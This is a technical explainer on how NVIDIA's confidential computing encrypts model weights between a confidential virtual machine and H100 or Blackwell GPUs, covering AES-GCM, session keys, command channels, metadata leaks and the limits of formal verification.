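# Encryption between the CPU and the GPU in confidential computing, and whether it can be formally verified

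## Why model weights are encrypted between the CPU and the GPU

Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can run or adapt the model without paying to train it. Companies often run their models on servers owned by someone else, usually a cloud provider, and on an ordinary server the owner's administrators can read anything in memory. Confidential computing refers to hardware features that prevent this. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, and these features extend protection to data that a processor is working on.

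CPUs had such features first. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares one physical server with others. In a confidential virtual machine (CVM), the CPU encrypts the memory and isolates it from the host, which is the physical server with its operating system, its administrators and its hypervisor, the program that creates and runs virtual machines. Intel calls this feature TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), and AMD calls it SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). Each CVM has its own memory key, which an AES engine on the CPU die uses to encrypt everything sent to the memory chips.

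Large models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, but a confidential virtual machine (CVM) does not by itself protect data on the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, and NVIDIA opened early access to the feature in July 2023. In the announcement, NVIDIA listed trained models among the valuable intellectual property that the feature should protect. When an H100 starts in confidential computing mode, its hardware blocks the host from accessing most of the GPU's memory. This protected memory is called the compute protected region (CPR), and weights can be stored there in plaintext.

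Weights are encrypted on their way from the CVM to the GPU's protected region because they have to pass through memory that the host can read and over the PCIe bus, which connects the CPU and GPU.

### The route from disk to GPU

Weights normally reach a CVM encrypted, either from a disk or over a network. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), the usual tools are LUKS, Linux's disk encryption, and TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. The disk controller or network card puts the ciphertext into memory that the CVM shares with the outside. Software in the CVM copies it into private memory and decrypts it there with a key that the host never sees. The model's owner can withhold that key until the CVM has proved what it is.

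At this point programs in the CVM can read the weights as plaintext, though the memory chips still hold them encrypted under the CPU's key. The weights cannot go to the GPU in this form. NVIDIA's CUDA user-mode driver, a closed library that runs inside the application's process, encrypts them again with AES-GCM, using a session key that the CVM and the GPU agreed on at start-up. The driver puts the ciphertext in a shared buffer. A copy engine, the GPU unit that moves data, fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, decrypts it in hardware, checks that nobody has altered it and writes the plaintext into the protected region. Results return the same way, except that the GPU encrypts them and the driver decrypts them.

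NVIDIA's documents support the outline of this account. In *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nertney (2023) describes how the virtual machine encrypts the data and the GPU copies it into its own memory and decrypts it there. The finer detail comes from researchers outside NVIDIA, Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They could not read the CUDA driver's code, so they loaded a modified copy of OpenSSL, the open-source cryptography library that the driver calls, and observed which keys passed through it. They matched those keys to the ones that the driver and GPU derive from their shared secret. They still call their description of how bulk data such as weights travels "reasoned speculation", because they could not see the code that arranges the transfer.

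Between disk and GPU, the weights are therefore encrypted under three unrelated keys in turn: the storage or network key, the CPU's memory key and the session key. They are in plaintext twice, first in the CVM, where they are accessible to any software that runs there, and then in the GPU.

### Why the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's memory

By default, a CVM cannot let the GPU fetch the weights directly from its private memory, although that would be simpler. Devices normally use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without involving the CPU. But the host decides which cards the server contains and which virtual machine gets each one, so a single malicious or reprogrammed device with access to private memory would undo the isolation. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that TDX and SEV-SNP let devices access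 only pages the CVM has marked as shared. A device that somehow read the other pages would get ciphertext, and the key never leaves the CPU.

Network cards and disks can work under this restriction because they only carry data and don't need it in plaintext. A GPU needs the weights in plaintext to multiply with them, so it has to be an endpoint of the encryption, with its own key and a secure place inside it to decrypt them.

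Data passes between the CPU and the GPU through shared memory pages called the bounce buffer (some papers, including Gu and colleagues', call it the "staging buffer"). Anyone who controls the host can read this buffer. The CPU's page isolation doesn't protect it, so its contents are safe only as long as the encryption is sound. A host can copy every byte that passes through and keep it for years, in case a key leaks or someone finds a flaw in the way the driver used the cipher.

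The buffer also slows transfers, because a CPU has to encrypt everything that goes in. NVIDIA measured about 4 gigabytes per second when it introduced the feature, and at that rate filling the 80 gigabytes of an H100 takes about twenty seconds. Any replacement for the encryption code has to match its speed as well as its output. Hardware encryption of the PCIe link is meant to make the buffer unnecessary eventually, but Gu and colleagues interpret the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590 to mean that it still supports only bounce buffers, both for the H100's generation and for its successor, Blackwell.

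The GPU's programs and the command buffers that control it also cross PCIe, and NVIDIA encrypts and authenticates these too. The secrecy of the weights depends on this, because a GPU that accepted a forged program would run the attacker's code on plaintext weights.

### Who the attacker is

A threat model describes what the attacker can do and which attacks the defender promises to stop. Here the attacker is whoever controls the server. Gu and colleagues list the boot firmware, host operating system, hypervisor and peripheral devices as possibly hostile, and they assume that the attacker can read the host's memory. In GPU confidential computing, the attacker may also watch and change the traffic between the CPU and the GPU, flash different firmware onto the GPU, move the GPU from one CVM to another, or pull it out of its slot.

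Hardware engineers routinely debug with PCIe analysers, which sit between the slot and the card and record all the traffic on the bus.

Denial of service is one of two kinds of attack that confidential computing does not promise to prevent. A host can always cut the power or refuse to run the virtual machine, and cryptography cannot stop that. Integrity protection can therefore detect tampering but cannot guarantee that a transfer completes. If the host flips a bit in the bounce buffer, the transfer should fail with a detected error, and the attacker gains only an outage, which it could have caused anyway.

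The other exclusion is physical work inside the chip package, such as opening it to probe the internal wiring or the memory stacked beside the processor. NVIDIA does not encrypt that memory, reasoning that everyday physical attack tools cannot reach it on the package. Gu and colleagues consider such probing difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That risk is a good deterrent against most thieves, but it protects weights less well than many other secrets, because every GPU that serves a model holds the same weights, or a share of them, and a well-funded attacker could afford to ruin several GPUs to read the weights once.

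The CVM is part of the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the protection to hold. An attacker who breaks into the CVM can read the weights in plaintext before they are encrypted for transfer to the GPU, so even perfect encryption of that transfer would not protect them. This risk is current, as Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers and security reviews, published from 2022 on, about flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX.

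### How AES-GCM works

AES is a block cipher. It uses a secret key to turn any 128-bit block into another 128-bit block that looks random to anyone without the key. We write E(X) for the AES encryption of block X under the session key, which is 256 bits long on NVIDIA's channel. AES alone encrypts only 16 bytes at a time and turns equal blocks into equal ciphertext, so encrypting a file requires a scheme for applying it repeatedly. Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), designed by David McGrew and John Viega, is one such scheme. NIST, the US standards institute, published the standard for it in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007). Preuß Mattsson, in *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)*, calls AES-GCM the most widely used algorithm of its type in the world.

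The sender gives GCM the key, the plaintext P and an initialization vector (IV), which is normally 96 bits long. The IV need not be secret, but it must be new for every message under the same key. The sender may add associated data A, such as a header, which GCM authenticates but does not encrypt. GCM outputs a ciphertext C, exactly as long as P, and a short authentication tag.

Encryption starts from a block called J0, which consists of the IV followed by a 32-bit counter set to 1. The sender increases the counter by one for each block of the message and runs AES on every result:

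keystream = E(J0 + 1), E(J0 + 2), E(J0 + 3), …

C = P XOR keystream

XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. If the plaintext bits are 1011 and the keystream bits are 0110, the ciphertext is 1101, and a second XOR with 0110 gives 1011 back. Decryption is therefore the same operation as encryption. GCM never runs AES in reverse, so nobody has to implement the inverse of AES or prove it correct.

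The 32-bit counter limits one message to about 64 gigabytes, so weights that fill an H100's memory are too large for a single message. Any large transfer is a series of messages, and each needs its own IV.

A keystream hides data but does nothing to stop changes. If an attacker flips one bit of C, the same bit of P flips on decryption. An attacker who knows how the weights are laid out could reverse the sign of a chosen weight this way without ever learning its value. The tag exists to catch this. To compute it, the sender first makes a secret block H = E(0), the encryption of an all-zero block, and then runs a function called GHASH. GHASH cuts A and C into 128-bit blocks, adds a last block that records their lengths, and works through the blocks X1 to Xm in order, starting from Y0 = 0:

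Yi = (Yi−1 XOR Xi) · H

The dot is multiplication in a finite field with 2^128 elements, an arithmetic in which the product of two blocks is again a block. The final Ym is a polynomial in H whose coefficients are the blocks of the message:

GHASH = X1·H^m XOR X2·H^(m−1) XOR … XOR Xm·H

GHASH by itself would be a poor seal. Everyone can see the ciphertext blocks, so an attacker who also saw the value of GHASH could solve the equation for H. The sender therefore covers it with one more AES output, the one from J0 that the keystream skipped:

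tag = GHASH XOR E(J0)

The receiver, which has the same key and knows the IV, recomputes the tag from the ciphertext it received. If the two tags match, decryption returns the plaintext. Otherwise, it returns only an error. Dworkin puts an attacker's chance of forging a message at roughly n/2^t, where n is the message length in blocks and t is the tag length in bits. For a 16-megabyte message and a 128-bit tag, this is about one in 2^108. NVIDIA's white papers loosely call the tag a signature. Both ends hold the same key and either could have made the tag, so it proves to the GPU that the data came from a holder of the session key but proves nothing to anyone else.

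AES-GCM is secure only if no IV repeats under the same key. Two messages that share an IV also share a keystream, so the XOR of their ciphertexts equals the XOR of their plaintexts, and anyone who knows one message can read the other. Their tags are also masked with the same value, E(J0), which usually lets an attacker work out the hash key H and then forge tags for altered messages.

Dworkin says that keeping IVs unique is almost as important as keeping the key secret. *AEAD Limits* (Günther, 2026), a draft on how much data one key may safely protect, allows AES-GCM to use each pair of key and IV only once.

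### Open, certified, attested, verified

Vendors and reviewers use several words for the trustworthiness of such a system, and readers easily take one for another.

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel-mode driver, which runs in the operating system of the CVM and negotiates the keys. It does not publish the CUDA user-mode driver, the GPU's firmware or the design of the AES hardware, and Gu and colleagues conclude that most elements of the system remain closed. Publishing the code lets outsiders look for errors, but it does not guarantee that anyone has looked, or that the binary on a given machine was built from that code.

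Certification means that a laboratory has tested a product against a standard. For AES-GCM, this happens through the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian government under the FIPS 140 standard. The tests feed a module chosen inputs and compare the outputs with known answers. They find gross mistakes well, but nobody could test every input, and an arithmetic error that affects one input in 2^60 would almost certainly go undetected. The standard also requires the module to generate its own IVs and its documentation to explain how they stay unique. Even so, Dworkin writes that uniqueness ultimately depends on the person who configures and maintains the system, whom the laboratory does not test. NIST has decided to revise the 2007 GCM text to drop tags shorter than 96 bits and clarify the guidance on IVs, and was still collecting comments in the summer of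 2026.

Attestation lets a verifier check a GPU's identity before trusting it. The verifier requests a report, which the GPU signs with a key derived from a secret that NVIDIA burned into its fuses at manufacture. The report contains 64 records, including hashes of firmware and configuration, and the verifier compares them with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. A match means that the chip is genuine and runs firmware that NVIDIA released. It does not show that the firmware is secure, since a version with an undiscovered flaw will also match. The verifier also has to rely on NVIDIA throughout, because NVIDIA makes the chip, signs the firmware and supplies the reference values.

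Formal verification is a proof about code. Somebody writes down in a mathematical language what a program should do, and a proof checker, itself a program, confirms that the code does this for every possible input, under stated assumptions. Work on cryptographic code usually aims at three properties:

- **Functional correctness.** For every key, IV and message, the code returns exactly the ciphertext and tag that the standard's formulas give. The standard allows any mathematically equivalent sequence of steps, and fast implementations use that freedom so heavily that their code looks nothing like the formulas above.
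- **Memory safety.** The code never reads or writes outside the memory it was given. The output of the CVM's encryption goes to a buffer that the host can read, so one misplaced write could put plaintext there.
- **No secret-dependent timing.** Neither the order in which instructions run nor the memory addresses they use depend on the key or the plaintext. Older AES software looked up values in tables at positions that depended on the key, and an attacker who shared the processor's cache could recover the key from the pattern of accesses.

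A proof of one of these says nothing about the others, so "formally verified" means little until somebody adds which property, of which code.

The security of a verified AES-GCM implementation depends on several assumptions. The written specification must agree with the standard, the proof checker must be sound, and the processor must execute instructions as the proof's model describes. If the proof is about source code, the compiler must translate that code faithfully. AES itself must be hard to break, which nobody has proved; people believe it because decades of attempts have failed. The code that calls the verified routine must also respect the routine's conditions. If the driver encrypts two different messages with the same key and IV, the implementation will compute both ciphertexts correctly, but the two outputs together can reveal the authentication key that the algorithm's last step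 is meant to protect.

NVIDIA makes one claim about formal verification. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that "immutability and formal verification provide the foundation" for a root of trust, the first component in a chain of checks and the one all later checks rely on. They name no property, specification or tool, and the sentence may describe roots of trust in general rather than NVIDIA's own. An outsider cannot give this claim as much weight as a published proof that anyone can rerun.

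Anyone who relies on this channel, or wants to put verified cryptography into it, needs to know three things about each step between the plaintext in the CVM and the plaintext in the GPU: who can see the code or circuit that performs it, what could be proved about that code or circuit, and who could prove it.

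## Trace the keys and the code that encrypt a weight transfer

A program loads a model onto an H100 by copying the weights in blocks, and starts each copy by calling a CUDA function such as `cudaMemcpyAsync`. It gives the function the block's address in the CVM's private memory, a destination address on the GPU and the block's length. Everything that protects the weights happens below this call, so the program passes no key or cipher and runs unchanged on a server without confidential computing.

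NVIDIA documents little of how a weight transfer is encrypted. A developer who had noticed the copy engine and SEC2 in the published driver code asked on the company's forum how the two work. The answer in *About CE and SEC2* was that these are internal names for parts of the chip that confidential computing requires, followed by "Unfortunately, we do not document these further."

### How researchers looked inside

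Tan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *PipeLLM*, found a way to intercept the encryption calls while trying to make the transfers faster. The closed CUDA library encrypts by calling an OpenSSL function, `EVP_EncryptUpdate`, which takes plaintext and returns ciphertext. A Linux program looks up such functions in shared libraries when it starts, and the user can have another library loaded first. If that library contains a function of the same name, the program calls that function instead.

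Their system uses this trick to encrypt weights before the GPU needs them. When CUDA calls OpenSSL, the substitute function copies the precomputed ciphertext into the buffer CUDA supplied.

Gu and colleagues took the idea for their modified OpenSSL from this work. They recorded the CUDA driver's calls while a small test program allocated GPU memory, copied data and started a GPU computation. They also added logging to the kernel-mode driver and to a second published driver, the Unified Virtual Memory (UVM) driver, which moves memory pages between CPU and GPU for programs that treat the two memories as one.

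Both methods require control of the guest system, so a host administrator cannot use them. An attacker who has broken into the CVM can use them and could collect the session keys the same way.

The recordings show which keys the CUDA driver used, but not what it did with the ciphertext afterwards. They apply only to the releases that Gu and colleagues ran, driver 550.54.15 with CUDA 12.4 and driver 570.86.15 with CUDA 12.8. NVIDIA can change the closed part in any release without outsiders noticing.

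### From private memory to the bounce buffer

Suppose the block holds 32 megabytes of weights. Before the first copy, the CUDA driver fetches its session keys from the kernel-mode driver through an interface named GetKMB. Gu and colleagues observed this exchange directly. Some of the keys are for SEC2 and others are for the copy engines. A copy-engine key has a name such as `lce0_h2d_user`, which stands for logical copy engine 0, host to device, user mode.

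The application then calls `cudaMemcpyAsync`. According to Tan and colleagues, the CUDA library detects that confidential computing is on and calls OpenSSL to encrypt the block with AES-GCM. OpenSSL reads the plaintext from private memory and writes the ciphertext directly into shared memory.

Their timings support this account. Without confidential computing, the call for a 32-megabyte block returned after 1.43 microseconds, because the GPU does the copying later. With it, the same call took 5,252 microseconds, and the call for a 1-megabyte block took 162.5 microseconds. The time grows roughly in proportion to the data, as it would if the CPU encrypted the whole block before the function returned. Sustained throughput fell from 55.31 to 5.83 gigabytes per second, somewhat above NVIDIA's early figure.

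Gu and colleagues saw the CUDA driver use host-to-device user keys, but they only infer that such a key encrypts a block of weights.

An experiment by Tan and colleagues gives stronger evidence that CUDA encrypts the weights in the OpenSSL call. They tested models of 13 to 175 billion parameters, including some too large for the GPU, whose weights had to cross the bus repeatedly. Confidential computing had cut throughput by as much as 88.2%, and replacing the output of the OpenSSL call with their own ciphertext brought the loss below 19.6%. If CUDA had encrypted these weights anywhere else, the replacement would not have improved throughput, or the GPU would have rejected the data. The experiment does not show which key CUDA used, since the substitute function could use whichever key CUDA passed to OpenSSL.

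In an ordinary copy, the CUDA library selects the key, the IV and the buffer, so anyone can inspect the cipher in OpenSSL but not the code that decides how to use it. NVIDIA's own description is less exact. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft, attributes the encryption to "the NVIDIA driver inside the VM". The only driver in its diagram is the kernel-mode one, so a reader could conclude that published code encrypts the weights.

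### From the bounce buffer to the protected region

No outsider has observed the copy engine's half of the transfer, because it takes place inside the chip. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe how the engine fetches and decrypts the data, and Gu and colleagues describe the integrity check.

The IV does not cross the bus in this direction. Tan and colleagues explain that the CPU and the GPU agree on a starting value and each advances its own count after every transfer.

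Gu and colleagues distinguish logical from physical copy engines. Physical engines move the data, and logical engines manage the physical engines and hold the keys. Software submits work to a logical engine through a channel, which is a queue of commands. All channels on one logical engine share its keys, but each channel keeps its own IVs.

According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the hardware in confidential computing mode also lets DMA engines read or write outside the protected region only with encryption on, and it blocks the GPU's compute cores from reaching outside the region at all. If these restrictions work as described, a faulty driver cannot make a copy engine write plaintext weights from the protected region into shared memory. They do not protect the CPU's side. If the CUDA driver mistakenly put plaintext into the bounce buffer, the tag check on the GPU would fail, but the host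 could already have read the weights.

### The same copy in published code

The UVM driver performs a very similar copy, and the code for its CPU half can be inspected. A program that keeps weights in unified memory, where the CPU and GPU share one address space, would presumably send them this way. *机密计算* ("Confidential Computing"), a Chinese-language blog post from 2024, reproduces much of the code with commentary. An indexed copy of one header file, *uvm conf computing*, declares the encryption function with the same parameters, which is some evidence that the blog copied the code faithfully.

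The driver works through the block one memory page at a time, normally 4,096 bytes. It encrypts each page from private memory into the bounce buffer and stores the tag in a separate shared buffer. Then it adds a command to the list it is preparing for the copy engine. The command switches the engine to decryption, supplies the address of the tag for comparison and starts the copy. A 32-megabyte block has 8,192 pages, so the driver encrypts 8,192 separate messages, each with its own tag.

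The decryption command contains no IV. In the opposite direction, the GPU encrypts, and the driver gives the engine addresses for both the IV and the tag. This fits Tan and colleagues' account of how the CUDA driver and GPU keep count. The published driver code shows only what the hardware receives, so we can't tell from it whether the engine checks the tag before writing the plaintext to GPU memory.

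Callers of the published encryption function must meet two conditions, which are written in its comments. The input, output and tag buffers must not overlap, or the result is undefined, and two threads must not use the same encryption context at once. The UVM driver meets the thread condition by taking a lock before each call. The page-by-page copy meets the overlap condition because the plaintext and ciphertext are in different memory. A proof of the cipher would have to assume both conditions, and someone would then have to show that every caller meets them. Only NVIDIA could do that for the CUDA driver's calls to OpenSSL, since nobody else can read the calling code.

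The kernel-mode driver has its own cryptographic library, separate from the OpenSSL that CUDA calls. Driver 535.43.02, which introduced confidential computing for the H100, added two open-source libraries, mbedTLS for cryptography and libspdm 2.3.1 for the SPDM protocol. The choice of library has changed between releases, so an auditor has to check the source for the installed version. A proof about one release's library does not apply to a release that uses different code.

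### The 44 session keys

When the driver initialises the GPU, the kernel-mode driver and the GSP agree on one secret through an SPDM handshake, and every session key comes from that secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys on an H100:

| Engine | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 2 | Control messages between the kernel-mode driver and the GSP, with one key per direction |
| GSP | 2 | Small memory transfers between the CVM and the GPU, with one key per direction |
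| GSP | 2 | Reports of memory faults sent to the CPU, with one key for faults in the compute cores and one for faults in other engines |
| SEC2 | 4 | Data and commands sent to SEC2, with an encryption key and a signing key for user mode and the same for kernel mode |
| SEC2 | 2 | Commands that erase GPU memory, with an encryption key and a signing key |
| Copy engines | 32 | Bulk data, with one key per direction for user mode and for kernel mode on each of eight logical engines |

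The copy engines account for 32 of the keys (8 × 2 × 2), which is most of the total. Eight of these are host-to-device user keys. If Gu and colleagues' inference is right, an ordinary weight copy uses one of those eight, depending on which logical engine the CUDA driver chooses.

The CUDA driver needs only the user-mode keys, of which there are at most 18 (two for SEC2 and sixteen for the copy engines). An attacker who stole these from the application's process could read weights out of recorded traffic, but could not forge the kernel-mode driver's messages to the GSP. This separation does not help if the shared secret leaks, because anyone who has it can derive all 44 keys. Each direction also has its own keys, so if the host records what the GPU sends out and feeds it back in as input, the tag check fails.

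The GSP is a small processor that manages the GPU's resources and takes commands only from the kernel-mode driver. It has its own AES hardware. Gu and colleagues counted the memory transfers that passed through it over one CVM's lifetime and found 453 reads and 3,941 writes, each between 8 and 4,096 bytes. Even if every transfer had been the largest size, the total would have been about 18 megabytes, so this path cannot have carried a large model's weights.

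The driver encrypts the contents of control messages in private memory and copies the result to a queue in shared memory. The GSP checks and decrypts each message before acting on it. Gu and colleagues decoded the traffic using the definitions of 1,588 command types in NVIDIA's development kit, and found that the queue's headers stay in plaintext.

SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it, so all six of its keys protect only traffic to the GPU. The drivers sign with HMAC, a keyed hash that reveals changes to a message without hiding its contents. Older drivers signed the commands that erase memory with SEC2's general kernel-mode key. Newer drivers have a dedicated pair of keys for these commands but seem to use only the signing key. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA plans to encrypt the commands later.

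It is also unclear which processor switches on confidential computing and attests the GPU. Gu and colleagues report that an NVIDIA talk assigned both jobs to the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). NVIDIA's patents assign them to SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. But anyone who wanted to verify the firmware would first have to find out which program does these jobs.

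### How the copy command reaches the GPU

A copy engine needs instructions that specify where the ciphertext is, how long it is and where the plaintext should go. Normally the driver writes these instructions into a command buffer in system memory, adds a pointer to that buffer to a ring-shaped queue and notifies the GPU that work is waiting. The GPU then follows the pointer and executes the instructions.

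In confidential computing mode, these instructions must also pass through shared memory, where a host that could forge a copy instruction could overwrite the wrong part of protected memory. Encrypting the instructions helps only if the GPU already has a trustworthy instruction to decrypt them, and that instruction also needs a trustworthy source.

The UVM driver solves this with SEC2. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the procedure by adding logging to the published code. At start-up, the driver sends SEC2 a set of commands signed with the kernel-mode HMAC key. The commands are unencrypted because they follow fixed patterns and contain no secrets. SEC2 checks the signatures, then runs the commands. They set up 16 work launch channels and 16 partner channels for confirmation, and place the channels' queues and fixed instructions in the protected region, which the host cannot access.

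From then on, SEC2 is not needed for each copy. Every job goes through a cycle on one of the work launch channels, which Gu and colleagues call "decrypt-then-run":

1. The UVM driver encrypts the job's instructions with the host-to-device kernel key of the channel's copy engine. It also encrypts a short launcher that contains the job's parameters, and puts both in shared memory.
2. A fixed instruction, already in the protected region, decrypts the launcher into the protected region.
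3. The launcher runs. It decrypts the job's instructions, sets up their queue in the protected region and starts them on another logical copy engine, which has its own keys.
4. The launcher signals the partner channel, which moves the work launch channel forward two places, back to the fixed decrypting instruction. The channel is then ready for another job.

The page-by-page decryption commands described earlier can be part of such a job. The GPU reports progress through small counters in shared memory. It encrypts them with device-to-host keys, and the driver decrypts them. Tampering with the job or the launcher should make a tag check fail rather than produce a forged command. SEC2's own queue pointers remain unprotected in shared memory, but the host still cannot produce a valid signature for commands it writes.

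No one outside NVIDIA has traced how the CUDA driver submits its copy commands. Gu and colleagues suppose that it uses something similar, partly because the driver fetches two user-mode keys for SEC2, one for encryption and one for signing. They expect the weights and the GPU programs that compute with them, which are large, to travel through the copy engines. They expect SEC2 to fetch and decrypt each program's arguments and launch settings, which are much smaller and which the driver used to write directly to the GPU.

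### Who performs each operation

The table below lists the operations that a weight transfer depends on. The entries for the CUDA driver's commands and CUDA's use of SEC2 are inferences, and those for the GPU's hardware and firmware are based mostly on NVIDIA's descriptions and patents.

Neither Gu and colleagues nor Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud report a machine-checked proof for any of these operations. Nertney and Mandakolathur's remark about formal verification can apply at most to the firmware check at start-up. Anyone with enough time could attempt a proof for the open-source parts, but only NVIDIA, or someone it gave the source or circuit design, could attempt one for the closed parts.

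| Operation | Who performs it | Cryptographic code or hardware | Source | Reported proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the GSP's firmware at start-up | FSP | Signature check in the GPU | Closed | None specified; NVIDIA makes only a general remark |
| Agree on the shared secret and derive the session keys | Kernel-mode driver and GSP | Driver: libspdm and mbedTLS in release 535.43.02, possibly others since; GSP: its firmware | Driver open, firmware closed | None |
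| Encrypt weights in an ordinary CUDA copy | CUDA user-mode driver | AES-GCM in OpenSSL | OpenSSL open, calling code closed | None |
| Encrypt weights held in unified memory | UVM driver | AES-GCM in the kernel-mode driver's library, which depends on the release | Open | None |
| Check and decrypt weights on the GPU | Copy engine | AES hardware | Closed | None |
| Sign the commands that set up the launch channels | UVM driver | HMAC in the kernel-mode driver's library | Open | None |
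| Check those signatures | SEC2 | Undocumented firmware and hardware | Closed | None |
| Encrypt copy commands for the launch channels | UVM driver | AES-GCM in the kernel-mode driver's library | Open | None |
| Decrypt and launch those commands | Copy engine | AES hardware | Closed | None |
| Protect the CUDA driver's own commands and program arguments | CUDA user-mode driver, with SEC2 as the likely receiver | Probably OpenSSL on the CPU; undocumented on the GPU | OpenSSL open, the rest closed | None |
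| Exchange control messages | Kernel-mode driver and GSP | Driver's library; AES hardware in the GSP | Driver open, GSP closed | None |

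## Check what the channel protects and what it leaves exposed

AES-GCM protects only the bytes that a driver passes to it. A host that watches the shared memory can see message headers, queue positions and completion signals, and it can time everything with its own clock. None of these contains weights, but some affect what the GPU does, so any assessment of the channel has to cover them too.

### What a secure channel must guarantee

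A channel between a CVM and a GPU should give five guarantees:

1. The content stays secret. Someone who copies everything in the bounce buffer should learn nothing about the values of the weights, or about any command that contains secrets.
2. The receiver notices tampering before it uses the data. This has to cover everything the receiver acts on, including a pointer that tells it where to find the next message.
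3. The receiver accepts each message once and in order, and notices when one is missing. An authentication tag does not ensure this, because a recorded message still has a valid tag when the host sends it again. The receiver needs a count that the host cannot change.
4. Each use has its own key, so a message from one engine or direction never passes as valid for another.
5. The designer states what sizes and timing reveal. AES-GCM ciphertext is as long as the plaintext, and longer messages take longer to process, so the host always learns something. A good specification says how much.

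Gu and colleagues rated each path between the CVM and the GPU for confidentiality and integrity. They point out that NVIDIA publishes only high-level overviews of the system, so outsiders have no specification to check it against.

The separation of keys looks sound. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the security firm CENSUS of H100s with Intel TDX on Google's cloud, describes a key store in the driver with 112 slots. The driver uses 44 of them, the same number of separate keys that Gu and colleagues listed on AMD hardware. Both counts cover only the driver's side, so they do not show how the GPU's firmware handles its copies of the keys.

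Replay protection on the copy engines depends on a separate IV counter for each channel. If the host resends old ciphertext, the engine checks it against a different IV and the tag check fails.

### The test system and the register scan

Gu and colleagues used a server with two AMD EPYC processors, SEV-SNP and eight H100 SXM5 GPUs, which sit on a shared board instead of in PCIe slots. The host did not support confidential computing across several GPUs, so they gave each CVM one GPU. They tested two CVMs, one for each driver release (550 and 570). They logged from inside the CVM and, for some tests, also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile administrator would.

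Before they examined the traffic, they checked whether the host could bypass it. A host normally controls a GPU through registers, small cells that hold settings and status, which it reaches through a 16-megabyte address window called BAR0. In confidential computing mode, a firewall on the GPU is supposed to block most of them. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with the mode off and then on:

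| Result of the read | Confidential computing off | Confidential computing on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |

In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues summarise this as the firewall hiding 99.78% of the control registers. That claim is too strong, because a zero could mean either that the firewall is hiding a register or that no register exists at that address. More than a tenth of the window already read as zero without the firewall. The drop in readable values, from about 333,000 fields to 1,042, or 99.7%, is a better measure. The program only performed reads, so it could not show whether a field that returns zero still accepts writes.

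Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of the 1,042 fields contain. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the fields do and why the host needs them. They found no weights or keys in the fields, but they could not rule out that some of the values are useful to an attacker.

### Control traffic

**Remote procedure calls.** The kernel-mode driver runs functions on the GSP by sending it control messages. The contents of these messages are encrypted, but Gu and colleagues dumped the shared memory and found plaintext headers with the queues' read and write positions, the sequence numbers and the message lengths. A host can therefore see when the driver makes a call. If a call is too long for one queue slot, the host can also infer its type with high accuracy.

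The host can change the positions as well as read them. Gu and colleagues conclude that changing them might make the GSP reorder, repeat or skip calls, which would break the third guarantee. They demonstrated the leak but report no experiment in which a GSP ran a call twice or out of order. The header has a checksum, but an ordinary checksum uses no key, so anyone who alters the header can recompute it. CENSUS reports that the IVs for SEC2 and the copy engines include counters and that those for the GSP do not, so an auditor would need to find out whether and how the GSP recognises a repeated message. The code that decides this is in closed firmware.

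How much the leak matters also depends on how often the driver makes these calls. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that launching a GPU program on a B200 took 3.45 microseconds without confidential computing and 15.7 with it, and attributes the difference to the encrypted command path to the GSP. If every launch produced a call, a host could count launches and track the timing of a computation.

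On the H100, Gu and colleagues instead saw the CUDA driver contact the kernel-mode driver mainly at start-up, when it created channels and fetched keys, and at clean-up. Their logging is more direct evidence than a delay, but they used an older GPU and older drivers, so both accounts could be right about their own systems.

**Small memory transfers.** Gu and colleagues also timed the 4,394 small transfers that the GSP handled over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the call itself took up most of it. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host that watches the call queue could therefore distinguish large transfers from small ones.

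This path carries too little data for a model's weights, as the previous section showed. Gu and colleagues recommend making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays. An observer can average out random delays if the same operation recurs often enough. Even with equal timing, the host may be able to see the size of a transfer unless the driver pads every transfer, because the ciphertext is in shared memory and is as long as the plaintext.

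**Memory faults.** When a GPU program touches memory it cannot access, the GPU reports a fault to the CPU. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that deliberately caused faults and found that the GSP encrypts and authenticates the reports. However, the host can still see a pointer that advances with each new fault, through BAR0 registers that NVIDIA originally intended for another purpose. Gu and colleagues rate the risk as low because faults are rare, but faults may be more frequent in a program that keeps its weights in unified memory, where they can be a normal part of moving pages.

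The signed commands that set up the UVM driver's launch channels reach SEC2 through a queue in shared memory. The queue's entries, the pointer to the newest entry and the completion signals are neither encrypted nor signed. A host could therefore try to direct SEC2 to other commands. SEC2's signature check should stop forged commands, so Gu and colleagues count this as a leak and only a partial loss of integrity.

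A signature shows who wrote a command but not when, so SEC2 could accept an old, genuine command unless it also checks a counter. CENSUS's description of SEC2's keys suggests that it checks one, but the check happens in SEC2's closed-source firmware.

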